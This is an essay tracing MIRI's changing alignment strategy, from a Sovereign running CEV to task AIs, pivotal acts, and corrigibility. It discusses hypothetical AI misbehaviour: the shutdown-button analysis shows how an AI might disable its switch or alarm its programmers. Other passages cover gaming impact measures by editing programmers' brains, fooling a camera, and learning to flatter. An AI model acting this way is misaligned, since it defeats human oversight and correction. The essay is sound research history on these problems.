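People who were close to MIRI disagree about when it changed its plan. In the 2025 discussion of MIRI's early plans, one participant recalled a deliberate switch around 2016, but wasn't confident of the date. The switch was from a Sovereign running CEV to a corrigible AI that could do enough science and engineering to stabilize the world. On this account, MIRI planned from the start that a team, probably of uploads (people running as computer programs after a brain scan), would then solve the full problem. Another participant put the switch in 2014 or 2015, but took those years from an AI-written summary, so they add no evidence.

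In a footnote to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai complained that what everyone on LessWrong knew twelve years earlier now takes hard-to-find evidence to establish. MIRI's way of working may have added to the confusion. Yudkowsky advised people to list all the problems with Sovereigns before considering which ones a task AI would make easier, because he feared that anyone who began with task AIs would drop problems too early. Researchers who followed this advice would have kept talking about Sovereigns after they stopped planning to build one first. A participant who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015 remembers it roughly this way, with a limited AI as the practical aim and the Sovereign as a good test case for thought experiments.

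The written record narrows down when this judgment was made. In October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke to Open Philanthropy's group, they were still discussing a project to build a Friendly AI. An early wording of the task AI entry, preserved in its revision history on LessWrong, credits the word "genie" to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so Yudkowsky cannot have written it before that book existed. This wording also presents the choice between genies and Sovereigns as more open than the later wording does. Its main argument for genies was that they might avoid some of the problems of Sovereigns. Its objections were that genies would tempt their users and that the work might only seem easier. The final version keeps only the first of these objections.

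The revisions are undated, but Arbital's entry numbers help to date them. Alexei Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), the site's page about itself, is number 3d and dates from 30 March 2015. Its change log mentions several entries with numbers beginning 1s that must have existed by 30 January 2016, and one numbered 3yw that existed by 1 June 2016. The task AI entry is 6w, and the CEV entry is 3c5. If Arbital numbered its entries in order of creation, with shorter numbers first, Yudkowsky started the task AI entry between the end of March 2015 and the end of January 2016, and the CEV entry after that but no later than 1 June 2016.

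Yudkowsky may well have changed his mind some time before writing it down, so 2014 remains possible. A switch as late as 2016 looks less likely for him, though the rest of MIRI may have taken longer. The order of the two entries matters more than the exact year. If the numbering is reliable, he wrote his long explanation and defence of CEV after he began arguing for a task AI. The numbers only show when he created each entry, and he could have added the sentence about a "second AI" in a later revision, but that would mean he was still recommending CEV even later.

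## The task AI proposed in its place, and Paul Christiano's objection

Yudkowsky wanted the first AI to have a job it could finish, but some jobs only sound as if they can be finished. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example of Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. An AI could do the same if it kept trying to become slightly more certain that the cauldron was full.

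### Why a bounded job might be easier

People can answer a task AI's questions before and during the work, which helps when an order has more than one meaning. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an AI being trained to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. By accident, all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of empty forest on cloudy ones. The trainers might have meant tanks, sunshine or just brighter pictures, and brightness is by far the simplest of these concepts. Ideally the AI would notice that several concepts fit and ask which one the trainers meant, but it wouldn't ask if it had already settled on brightness.

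Limiting a task AI's power also changes what its builders have to get right. A Sovereign's builders have to make sure that an enormous search through possible plans ends with a good one. For a task AI, Yudkowsky writes in *Limited AGI*, the precaution becomes "don't run the search". This is harder than it sounds because more power helps with almost any goal, so the AI would have a reason to seek it at many points in its work, and the builders would have to deal with every one.

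In his Arbital entry on task AIs, Yudkowsky estimates that these advantages, and the smaller amount that the builders would have to explain, might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" while leaving the AI powerful enough for a pivotal act. This is a modest claim for the plan that replaced CEV as a first project, but it gives anyone who thinks CEV is impossible good reason to prefer a task AI.

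The easier problem may also hide some of the difficulties, so Yudkowsky advised people to think about Sovereigns first. For example, someone who starts with a car-painting robot may never ask whether the AI would keep its goals after rewriting itself, a question that anyone planning a Sovereign has to consider.

### Painting one car pink

Yudkowsky's test of a safe task AI is whether people could ask it to paint all the cars on Earth pink and get only that. He warns that the AI might paint everything pink to avoid missing anything that could count as a car. It might use white paint, because white is cheaper and looks pink under a pink light. It might shoot people who stood between the painter and the car, or build nanomachines that finished the painting and then kept copying themselves. People would also want an abort button that stopped the nanomachines as well as the AI, but MIRI never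 found a formula for the corrigibility this requires.

Before any of this, the AI has to learn what the goal is. If a trainer holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam, the AI may learn to pursue pink pixels in the webcam's image, or trainers who hold up pictures. In a comment under the same Arbital entry, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, described a real case he had heard about from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. She and her colleagues had shown a robot how to put a block into a slot and trained it to recognise success. The robot then held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared in the camera images to be inside. Christiano thought they had solved this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints.

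Suppose the AI already knows what a pink car is and is told to paint just one. Yudkowsky hoped that mild optimization, low impact and conservatism would together capture what "just" means in that instruction.

An AI that optimizes mildly, asked to paint a car pink, does it reasonably well and stops. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why capping the AI's score does not produce this behavior. Suppose the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car earns nothing. The AI can never be certain of success, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance to one with a 0.999 chance, and it will prefer to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars if that raises the chance slightly further. Letting the AI accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance allows a modest plan but does not require one, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also passes. A plan to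 build a second AI that pursues the goal without limit can pass too. Mild optimization therefore has to exclude handing the job to something that tries harder, including a rewritten version of the same AI.

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a partial solution called the quantilizer. Roughly, it compares possible outcomes with what would happen if it did nothing, and aims for a random one in the best 1 per cent rather than the very best. A quantilizer has a reason not to turn itself into something that tries harder. But it tends to fall short of good outcomes that would be very improbable if it did nothing, and the success of a pivotal act is probably one of those.

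A low-impact AI paints the car with as few side effects as it can. The hope is that people won't have to list everything they care about, because a big change may be much simpler to define than a bad one. Arbital's *Low impact* considers a penalty on each plan $\pi$ in proportion to the difference it makes:

$$\text{penalty}(\pi) \propto \mathbb{E}\big[d(o_{\pi_0}, o_{\pi})\big]$$

Here $o_{\pi}$ is the outcome of the plan, $o_{\pi_0}$ is the outcome if the AI does nothing, and $d$ is the distance between them, such as how far the atoms have moved. The penalty is the average distance the AI expects.

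Some terrible plans have a low penalty, and a usable measure has to exclude them. After curing cancer, the AI might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. It might edit its programmers' brains so that they behaved as if it had done nothing, or spread across the galaxies to keep everything else from changing. It might reason that any action changes the weather eventually, so deliberately causing a hurricane adds no penalty. After painting the car, it might stop people from noticing the new colour.

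A low-impact AI can't simply exempt all the consequences of finishing its task. If the task were to paint something pink, the effects of using paint made of self-copying nanomachines would be exempt too. A pivotal act makes the problem harder because it is meant to have an enormous effect on the future. The AI has to allow that effect while keeping the others small, and to tell them apart it may need the knowledge of human values that low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had made some early suggestions, but most had not survived criticism.

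A conservative AI keeps to things that closely resemble the examples people have approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule is "odd numbers", but that also includes -1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is still simple and includes far fewer strange cases. In the same way, an AI that has seen five good burritos should make a sixth much like them. Its trainers would then not have to show it separate examples of burritos poisoned with botulinum, ricin and radioactive iodine. The concept has to exclude all of these without becoming so narrow that only exact copies of the first five burritos count.

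A conservative planner also prefers familiar methods. If the AI found a loophole in its impact measure and planned to turn everything into pink cars, it would eventually have to take stars apart for more paint. Because that step looks nothing like earlier plans, the AI would not take it automatically and could show it to its users instead. This should work better for cars than for a pivotal act, because nobody has performed a pivotal act. Many of the important steps would be unfamiliar, and the people checking them would have few approved examples to compare them with.

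Each property makes up for weaknesses in the others. An AI that only minimized its impact might go to extremes to remove the last trace of it. An AI that only optimized mildly might find an easy way to finish its task that also destroyed the galaxy. In March 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on such problems. MIRI's research agenda that year (Taylor et al., 2016) included conservative concepts and impact measures among its eight topics, so the task AI was by then part of MIRI's research as well as Yudkowsky's strategy.

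### Christiano's pseudo-genie

Christiano doubted that people needed to give a task AI its orders themselves. He favoured what he and Yudkowsky called act-based AI, which predicts what its user would do, want or approve of next, and acts on that prediction. The two argued about it in the comments under Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on task AIs, mostly or entirely in 2015.

In this discussion, Yudkowsky compared a Sovereign running CEV with a task AI, which he called an "online genie", and thought the Sovereign would probably be much harder to build. Christiano replied that he had been comparing the genie with an act-based AI, not with a Sovereign. To make the comparison exact, he suggested taking any design for a genie and changing only how it consults people. Wherever the genie would consult a person, the modified AI, which he called a pseudo-genie, does so only with a small probability. Otherwise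 it predicts what the person would have said and acts as if they had said it. If Anna's genie asks her a hundred questions a day, a pseudo-genie might ask her one and predict her answers to the other ninety-nine.

He thought that getting those ninety-nine answers from Anna would add little safety and have serious drawbacks. A genie needs people for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. To make the decisions well, people would have to consult other AIs, and those AIs would also need human decisions, so the human work could grow exponentially. A genie would therefore be at an enormous disadvantage against AIs that didn't wait for people. Christiano also doubted that a genie could do without predictions, because he saw little hope of defining an instruction such as "do no harm" except by predicting what the user would call a harm.

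Yudkowsky thought that predicting everything people want would be much harder than carrying out one modest order safely. He argued that a cautious genie might make a burrito even if it could not predict what people would think of the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. He wanted predictions that people could know to be reliable at the most critical moments. The example has dated, since any current chatbot can discuss that subject at length, but a plausible discussion would not meet his standard.

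Christiano answered that errors about human wishes need not be catastrophic. If the pseudo-genie guesses wrongly how Anna wants to run her company, she gets something she didn't quite want, and she can correct it. The catastrophe both men feared was an AI that intelligently pursued alien goals. Christiano thought a wrong guess would not lead to this if the AI understood that human values are the things humans want. Even without a subtle understanding of Anna's values, for instance, it would not predict that she would give orders that led to her death. He also thought people could train a classifier to flag any instruction with even a 1 per cent chance of a vigorous objection, and that it would catch most of the instructions people would object to.

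Yudkowsky disagreed even about the orders that led to Anna's death, at least for early AIs. A later AI might predict her perfectly and still kill her. If it searches hard enough for plans she would approve, it may find a lethal one that she would approve by mistake, and it would then be right that she will say yes. He called a useful design that never killed anyone unless it made a factual error "a full in-principle solution to Friendly AI", and he would not grant such a solution as one step in an argument.

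Christiano said he was claiming less than that. His weak claim was that if the original genie is safe, the pseudo-genie can fail catastrophically only by making an inaccurate prediction. His strong claim was that if the user behaves sensibly, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He set aside the difficulty that the AI might believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the user, and so make bizarre predictions.

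Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim in a reply on 31 December. He added that Anna might answer her one real question differently if she knew nothing about the ninety-nine before it. He had more doubts about the strong claim, which he illustrated with ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, but its balls are white. The person finds the mistake absurd, although the guess was reasonable given the AI's evidence.

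Small errors might also add up. Suppose Anna would give some important warning about once in every hundred rounds of orders. In any single round, the pseudo-genie is most likely to be right if it predicts that she won't give it. But if it makes that prediction in all hundred rounds, nobody gives the warning.

### Where they really disagree

Both men accepted that a safe genie could do without most human orders if it predicted people accurately enough. They disagreed about whether the AIs people ought to build first would have that ability, and Yudkowsky expected most of them to lack it. One type he had in mind, the behaviorist genie, might know enough about matter to invent nanotechnology but would model human minds only in very limited ways, if at all. Nobody could turn it into a pseudo-genie, because that would require the knowledge of people that its builders would have deliberately left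 out.

They also wanted to do different research. In the comments under *Low impact*, Christiano argued that people need not define impact by hand. An AI that can learn what a big change is can use that concept to predict which changes people will consider important. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, its predictions should be at least as good as giving every big change a 1 per cent chance of being important. Yudkowsky replied that people can check only a limited number of predictions. A team of ten, each making four detailed checks and forty quick ones, gets through 440 items a day. If the AI notices a catastrophic action but ranks it 1,000th on the list of possible dangers, the team will miss it. He also feared that a rule learned from examples, which nobody fully understood, would fail when a more capable AI found options unlike any of those examples.

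Christiano thought this was a question for experiment. In the Arbital discussion of the pink cars, he pointed out that learning had a better record than hand-coding. He suggested that people concentrate on whatever AIs could not learn and leave the rest to better learning systems in the future. Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches, but he doubted that experiments would settle the matter in time, because Christiano could respond to a simple AI's failure by expecting a better predictor to succeed, while Yudkowsky could respond to its success by objecting that the test was too similar to the training.

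Christiano acknowledged in the same Arbital discussion that his own approach also had a gap. It needs a judge, human or machine, that can evaluate the AI's proposals without being fooled by something only the AI has thought of. Since the judge would examine perhaps 1 per cent of cases, it could use fifty times as many resources as the AI. Christiano thought this would probably be enough, because the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. But he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

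Yudkowsky guessed that they disagreed because Christiano did not share his sense that enough small faults together are fatal. He compared building a smarter-than-human AI safely on the first try to building a space shuttle that blows up if one rubber O-ring is at the wrong temperature. Christiano replied that most of their practical disagreements probably came from different approaches to research rather than different levels of optimism.

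That may explain their choice of research problems, but the O-ring is more important to the choice of a first AI. If people can survive an AI's mistakes, they can correct a pseudo-genie as they go and consult it less and less. But if a single mistake can kill everyone, it's worth having Anna answer all hundred questions herself, even if it is tedious. The burden on her also depends on how long she has to continue. Christiano's objection is strong against a genie that people would rely on for decades in competition with faster AIs, but weaker against one that stops after a single pivotal act, because that limits the number of human decisions.

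Even if Christiano was right, his argument is no reason to return to CEV as the goal of the first AI. A pseudo-genie predicts what Anna would say if it asked her now, whereas CEV depends on what she and everyone else would want if they knew more.

### The temptation of giving orders

Letting people choose the orders also lets them choose badly or selfishly. Yudkowsky calls this moral hazard, and on Arbital he describes it as the obvious disadvantage of a task AI. The developers of a Sovereign are tempted mainly while building it, when they could write their own wishes into its goal. At that stage they may not yet have any special power over everyone else, and once the Sovereign is running, it no longer takes their orders. The users of a task AI are tempted for as long as they use it, because they could ask for something for themselves with every new order.

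Making the AI safer in the ways Yudkowsky proposed would not remove this temptation. If Anna wanted to become a dictator, she could break the project into tasks of limited scope. The AI might show her every large side effect and every unfamiliar step, but she would be the one approving them. A pseudo-genie would be no better, since it would predict all her orders, including the selfish ones.

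## 2017: ending the danger first and deciding the long-run future later

A task AI tempts its users, so it matters how much MIRI wanted them to decide with it. In 2017, MIRI wanted them to end the immediate danger and decide the long-run future later. *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, an appeal to donors dated 1 December, explains this as a chain of steps that starts with a good future and works back to research that people could do at the time (MIRI, 2017).

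By April 2017, MIRI's senior staff had concluded that AGI was more likely to arrive soon than they had previously thought, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). One reason was AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. The researchers disagreed about dates, and as a group they still saw a good chance that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But 2035 was only 18 years away, and Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was to start with a task AI if AGI was 20 years away or less.

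### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI chose the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome would most likely come about, and then asked the same question about each answer. This method finds the most likely route to success, which can still be unlikely. For example, using illustrative figures that are not MIRI's, if a good long-run future has a 5 per cent chance and one route accounts for four-fifths of that chance, people should probably take that route even though it has only a 4 per cent chance of working. MIRI also thought the world should put some effort into less likely routes, but did not name them.

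MIRI's reasoning started from the goal of humanity working out the best possible long-run future and bringing it about, in a way that goes well for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say much with confidence about what such a future looks like. People would therefore first need a stable period after the danger from AI has ended and before anyone has decided the long-run future. They might use it, for example, to improve their judgement or to solve the full alignment problem for AIs that act entirely on their own.

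People can't deliberate calmly while somebody might destroy the world, so the stable period has to come after what MIRI called the acute risk period. That is the time when someone could destroy the world with AI soon after learning to build it. Ending it would take a powerful technology. MIRI thought several future technologies might be enough, and a reader named Issa guessed that it had brain emulation and human enhancement in mind. But MIRI expected AGI to arrive first. If it had expected enhancement first, the same reasoning would have favored enhancement.

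The AI in the chain is a task AI that does a fairly small number of science and engineering jobs. A project could build one safely only if it was far enough ahead of its rivals to spend a long time on safety, and if its developers understood the system's inner workings. MIRI wanted the developers to be able to explain what all of the AI's advanced computation was for, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unexpected holes. They would then make only changes that kept such an explanation possible.

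The last step is choosing designs. MIRI doubted that anyone could retrofit alignment to most kinds of AGI without delays of several years. A project two years ahead of its rivals can't spend four years working out how its own AI works, so well before anyone builds AGI, researchers need to choose designs they can understand. MIRI aimed its research at this step and planned to share what it learned with the leading developers.

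### Why the long-run future had to wait

MIRI expected a catastrophe if people made irreversible decisions about the long-run future under strong time pressure. People might choose the wrong future, or choose a good one and fail to get the AI to bring it about.

Yudkowsky gave an example of a wrong choice in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and his colleagues published in 2022. People on Earth might decide, perhaps by a vote, that emulations (uploaded people) are not real people. If nearly all minds in the later universe were emulations, 99.9 per cent of its inhabitants might then have no civil rights. Yudkowsky thought this could be much worse than a universe full of paperclips.

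A team with a hundred years to decide could hear from people who disagreed, including the first emulations, while a team with six months might treat the question of the long-run future as a detail. Haste also makes it harder to carry out a good choice, because the team has less time to discover that its AI has learned, for example, to treat agreement as understanding.

A decision is more dangerous when it is both hurried and irreversible than when it is only one of these. MIRI tried to avoid that combination by having people end the danger quickly and then take their time deciding the long-run future. It didn't entirely succeed, because the pivotal act that ends the danger is itself a hurried decision that people may be unable to undo.

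Still, the people who perform a pivotal act have much less to get right. They need to keep everybody alive and leave the important choices open, which they can do without knowing what the best future is. That seems a good reason to take the steps in this order, as long as whoever controls the AI afterwards leaves those choices open. Bensinger later defended the two steps against critics who think people could have CEV ready in time for the first AI.

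### The least AI that would be enough

MIRI called the AI in its chain a minimal aligned AGI because it would have only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. Every further capability would also have to be aligned and could fail. At least two people misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do the bare minimum of safety work and then launch. Bensinger corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explaining that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its capabilities to a minimum.

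He did not think developers could make up for poor safety work by keeping the AI weak. A good plan should still work, or at least fail safely, if the AI turns out much smarter than they intended. One reader asked whether developers could take an AI with a known fault and run it well below the level of ability at which the fault would appear. The reply was that developers would probably be in a really bad position if they had to rely much on this with their first AGI.

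Issa also wondered whether the minimal aligned AGI was a separate machine that would build the task AI. MIRI's plan would then have grown from one step (build a Sovereign) to two and then to three. The two terms more likely describe the same AI. In his November document, Yudkowsky wrote that an adequate project would aim for the minimal AGI that could prevent the next project from destroying the world, which is what the task AI was meant to do.

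### Choosing the act

Yudkowsky wrote in *Minimality principle* (2017) that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next ones from destroying the world six months later. He judged a plan's danger by the kind of thinking the AI would have to do, not by how risky its actions looked. For example, a campaign to persuade every government to ban AI looks gentler than building a machine that scans brains, but it would need an AI that was very good at understanding and influencing people. The scanner might need one that knew mostly about physics and biology.

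Yudkowsky applied the same rule to how the AI searches for solutions. An AI that searches every field at once is more dangerous than one that searches only chemistry. If it sometimes has to search more widely, it should need permission each time, and people should check the results before it continues.

The act also has to be large enough to stop every later project. Arbital's entry on pivotal acts lists three main examples of what a task AI might do. It could upload people and run them at speeds closer to an AI's. It could prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only temporarily, and ideally with only acceptable damage. Or it could develop nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these, or to people of greatly enhanced intelligence.

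Making a billion dollars on the stock market would not count as ending the danger. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Jessica Taylor recalled suggesting at MIRI that somebody might use AI to make billions of dollars, and being told it had to be much bigger than that. Yudkowsky did not count a nuclear attack on every chip factory either, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation or find algorithms good enough to build AGI with the chips they had left. MIRI later argued that no easy act would be powerful enough to work.

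Yudkowsky's best-known example is to "melt all GPUs", the chips that run most advanced AI. In conversations MIRI released in 2021, he described nanomachines that would copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy only these chips. In his fuller version, they would also stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU until somebody lifted the block.

He doesn't advocate doing this. He uses the example because it is roughly as powerful as a pivotal act needs to be, and because he thinks any act that powerful would be politically unacceptable. If somebody is outraged, he can reply that he doesn't plan to do it. He also considers it harder than necessary, because the nanomachines would have to search the whole Earth for GPUs without harming people or vital infrastructure, which would require the AI to get many details right.

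Yudkowsky has an easier act in mind but has not made it public. Dai, who seems to know what it is, suspected that it had similar problems but wasn't sure he was free to discuss it. The secrecy makes the strategy hard to judge, because making money is clearly too weak, melting all the GPUs is very hard to do safely, and the strategy depends on there being something in between. The public examples help only a little. People can at least study uploading as engineering, but preventing all hostile superintelligences is a result, with no indication of how an AI would achieve it.

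### What became of extrapolated volition

In its December appeal, MIRI wrote only that humanity should work out the best possible future. It did not mention CEV, so a donor who remembered the 2004 paper might have wondered whether MIRI had quietly abandoned the idea.

Yudkowsky's document from the month before makes that unlikely. It lists what a project would need before it was fit to build the first AGI, and MIRI's list in the appeal is nearly the same. One requirement is a commitment to the common good, which the appeal leaves undefined. For Yudkowsky, an adequate commitment meant that the project's members and leaders explicitly supported "something like coherent extrapolated volition as a long-run goal", if AGI technology allowed it. If it didn't, they should carefully preserve human values and the rights of sentient beings while people became more intelligent by some other route. He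 also wrote that people might later want to use the first AGI to help build a "cleaner and more stable AGI to run a CEV".

Yudkowsky therefore still had CEV, or something close to it, as his endpoint, but MIRI described that endpoint more neutrally in public. When Issa asked for more detail about the requirements, Bensinger also left out CEV. He explained the common good in nearly the same terms as Yudkowsky had: the welfare of people on Earth now, very large long-term benefits, and enough moral humility not to rush into every idea that sounds good. He added that some of these topics were fairly sensitive, and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. This may be why the appeal did not mention CEV, although MIRI may also have thought that donors did not need the detail.

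The plan had also become somewhat looser. "Something like" CEV leaves room for a different procedure, and if people made themselves more intelligent instead, perhaps nobody would ever need to run CEV. This is a smaller change than it seems, because the 2004 design already let humanity replace CEV or switch it off.

However, the neutral wording hides a possible disagreement. Almost anyone can accept that humanity should work out its own future, but a government that rejected CEV might not trust a project whose leaders had all committed themselves to something like it. Yudkowsky wanted that commitment because it would stop the leaders from imposing their own ideas, but such a government could see the commitment itself as one of those ideas.

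### Who would hold the controls

Several groups would have to act in turn. AI researchers would choose designs that people could understand. An adequate project, which MIRI thought might be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration, would build the task AI and use it to end the danger. During the stable period, "relevant actors", whom MIRI did not identify, would learn what they needed to know, and humanity would then choose its future.

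At least two people took the chain for MIRI's own plan. Bensinger replied that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". In a comment on another person's chart of AI strategies, Bensinger separated MIRI's own strategy from what it wanted "some group in the world to do", and added that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop".

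On this account, somebody else would operate the task AI, but MIRI did not think any existing project met all the requirements. Yudkowsky wanted everyone in charge, including the board, to understand how hard and dangerous alignment was. He also wanted the board not to object if the technical leaders kept a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the public. He wanted security good enough that even a major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort.

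Yudkowsky expected a period of at least a year when a project could not yet align its AI well enough for a pivotal act, but could destroy the world at once by removing the safeguards and running the AI at full power. Anyone who stole the code during that period could do the same. The project would therefore need secrecy and a lead of about two years over everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought DeepMind might have a chance if it made large changes, and that OpenAI was further behind. A single global project could spend ten more years on alignment, and he imagined that a wiser civilization would choose this approach. But he advised people not to attempt such a project on Earth, because he expected it to end up under leaders who could not be trusted with AGI.

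Yudkowsky was most pessimistic about finding a technical leader who could foresee problems before they killed everyone. He wrote that, relative to the world of 2017, he thought this "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", though he would not entirely rule out a project led by Christiano. This qualifies Bensinger's statement that MIRI was not an AGI shop. MIRI did not intend to build the AI itself, but Yudkowsky, its founder, expected that a successful project would probably need to place great trust in him or Soares, MIRI's executive director.

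Taylor and Habryka disagreed in 2025 about how much power MIRI had expected such a project to hold. Habryka thought none of the examples on Arbital amounted to taking over the world. As he remembered it, MIRI's strategy was to make progress on alignment, build up a research field and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. He pointed out that an international ban on AI would also be a pivotal act, and complained that people often take the term to mean world conquest. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* attributes this to most people having picked up the term from context after MIRI released its 2021 conversations, without ever reading the definition.

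Taylor answered that people at MIRI had thought at the time that a pivotal act required AGI. They had also expected the leading team to be so far ahead that its AI could give up a lot of efficiency and still face no serious competition. Such a lead would resolve Christiano's worry that a task AI waiting for human orders would lose to faster AIs, but it would also give the team enormous power over everybody else. Taylor did not claim to know that MIRI wanted this power for itself, and said that MIRI's confidentiality made its intentions hard to judge. Habryka agreed that he understood much less about the four or five years in which MIRI kept its research confidential by default.

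Yudkowsky's document supports Taylor on the amount of power. He expected that the operators could barely control the first task AI and that it could not defend anyone against a true superintelligence. The operators would therefore have to watch every other AGI project so closely that it would be simpler and safer to do any further work on their own machine. Even if they let other people use AGI, they would need to be able to stop anything that might destroy the world. In either case, one group would have a veto over everything people did with AGI, including uploading, enhancing human intelligence and building a second AI to run CEV.

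The stable period would therefore leave humanity's choices open only if the operators allowed it. Yudkowsky warned that if they rejected CEV or its recommendations, humanity might permanently lose almost everything valuable in its future. Appointing overseers might only move the problem, because they would face temptation too, as Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* cautions. The same entry gives this temptation as one reason to want an AI running something like CEV eventually, since it would limit how long anyone held such power.

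## 2020 to 2022: MIRI judges both routes out of reach

MIRI's 2017 plan depended on research that would give developers an AI design they could understand. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that MIRI's main effort of this kind had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

The researchers had been looking for new foundations for AI that people could align. They wanted at least parts of an AI's thinking to be transparent, so they did not want to rely on gradient descent. That method trains nearly all current AI through many small numerical adjustments, producing systems that work but that nobody designed piece by piece. Soares did not know whether his team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Money does not seem to have been the obstacle, since MIRI expected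 to spend a little over $7.4 million that year and held no formal fundraiser. Soares was more worried about speed, because at that pace somebody else might build AGI first.

The announcement covered one research programme and did not mention CEV. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others looked for something new. But MIRI had no better plan, and its research leaders were still "quite pessimistic" about most proposals they had seen from others.

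### Two approaches that fail for different reasons

Yudkowsky gave a broader verdict in 2022 in *AGI ruin*, a list of dangers that MIRI publishes. In point 24, he divides alignment into two approaches: building a Sovereign that runs CEV, or building a corrigible AI that doesn't want exactly what people want.

He thinks both are unworkable, for different reasons, and that people who mix them up can confuse themselves about how hard alignment is. For example, someone who hears that human values are too complicated to teach may answer that the AI only has to obey. If the same person is then told that a capable AI has reasons not to obey, they may answer that this won't matter if it shares our values. Each answer is sensible, but they are about two different kinds of AI.

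By 2016 Yudkowsky had decided that nobody could write CEV by hand, and imagined a system that would learn the necessary concepts from people. In 2022 he rejected this too, at least for a first attempt. He called CEV "unteachable on-the-first-try" because the training data, the learning method and the thing to be learned were all far out of reach.

Other points in the list help to explain why. The training data would have to come from people, who make systematic mistakes. If they reward flattery, an AI that learns perfectly from them will learn to flatter. Training may also produce a different goal from the one the trainers had in mind, just as natural selection shaped humans only to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception.

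A wrong goal is also harder to notice than a wrong belief. An AI with a mistaken theory of chemistry will see its experiments fail, but one with a mistaken idea of what people would want on reflection may succeed at everything it tries. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

These problems affect any goal an AI learns in training. They are worst for CEV because there is so much to learn and nobody can correct the AI afterwards. The argument from natural selection rests on a single case, though, and gradient descent may work differently. Yudkowsky acknowledges the single data point, but answers that it is the only time anyone has seen an optimization process produce general intelligence.

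Yudkowsky calls the corrigible route "less so than CEV, but still lethally unworkable". He doesn't explain why it is less unworkable than CEV, but his earlier writing suggests a reason. A corrigible AI can be safe even if its goal is somewhat wrong, so its builders have less to teach it. But almost any plan goes better if the AI stays switched on, so accepting shutdown has to be taught as an exception. He compares the builders to people who train a system until it understands arithmetic and then want it to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. It may learn to give that answer in training, but he expects the exception to break down when the system meets unfamiliar problems.

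### The shutdown problem with numbers

MIRI had tried to define a corrigible AI mathematically. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied an AI with a shutdown button. They wanted it to shut down when somebody pressed the button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. Any helpers it built had to obey the button too. If nobody pressed the button, the AI should do its job. They did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real AI, but shutdown is the crudest form of correction, so it was a good place to start.

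In their model, the AI acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again, always choosing whatever has the highest expected score. Suppose that painting a car is worth 10 points and that there is an even chance of the programmers pressing the button first. (These numbers are only illustrative.) For 1 point's worth of trouble, the AI can disable the button, or it can alarm the programmers so much that they are certain to press it. Its expected scores depend on how many points it gets for shutting down:

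| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If shutting down is worth 2 points, leaving the button alone gives the AI half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. Disabling the button gives it 9, so it resists. If shutting down is worth 20, it does best by alarming the programmers, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. If finishing and shutting down are both worth 10, it leaves the button alone. With these numbers, any value for shutting down between 8 and 12 would have the same effect, but the range shrinks if the AI loses fewer points by interfering with the button.

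The two values also have to stay close as the AI's prospects change. If it wins the lottery, for instance, it can suddenly achieve more by carrying on. Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference deals with this by adding a correction. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants to keep its off switch but wants neither to press it nor to stop others from pressing it. In the 2015 version, the AI's score is $U_N$, its score for the job, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, its score is $U_S + f(a_1)$, where $U_S$ rewards it for shutting down properly and

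$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1]$$

For each first action $a_1$, the correction $f$ makes the outcomes with and without a button press equally good on average for the AI. The AI then has no incentive to change the chance of a press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working.

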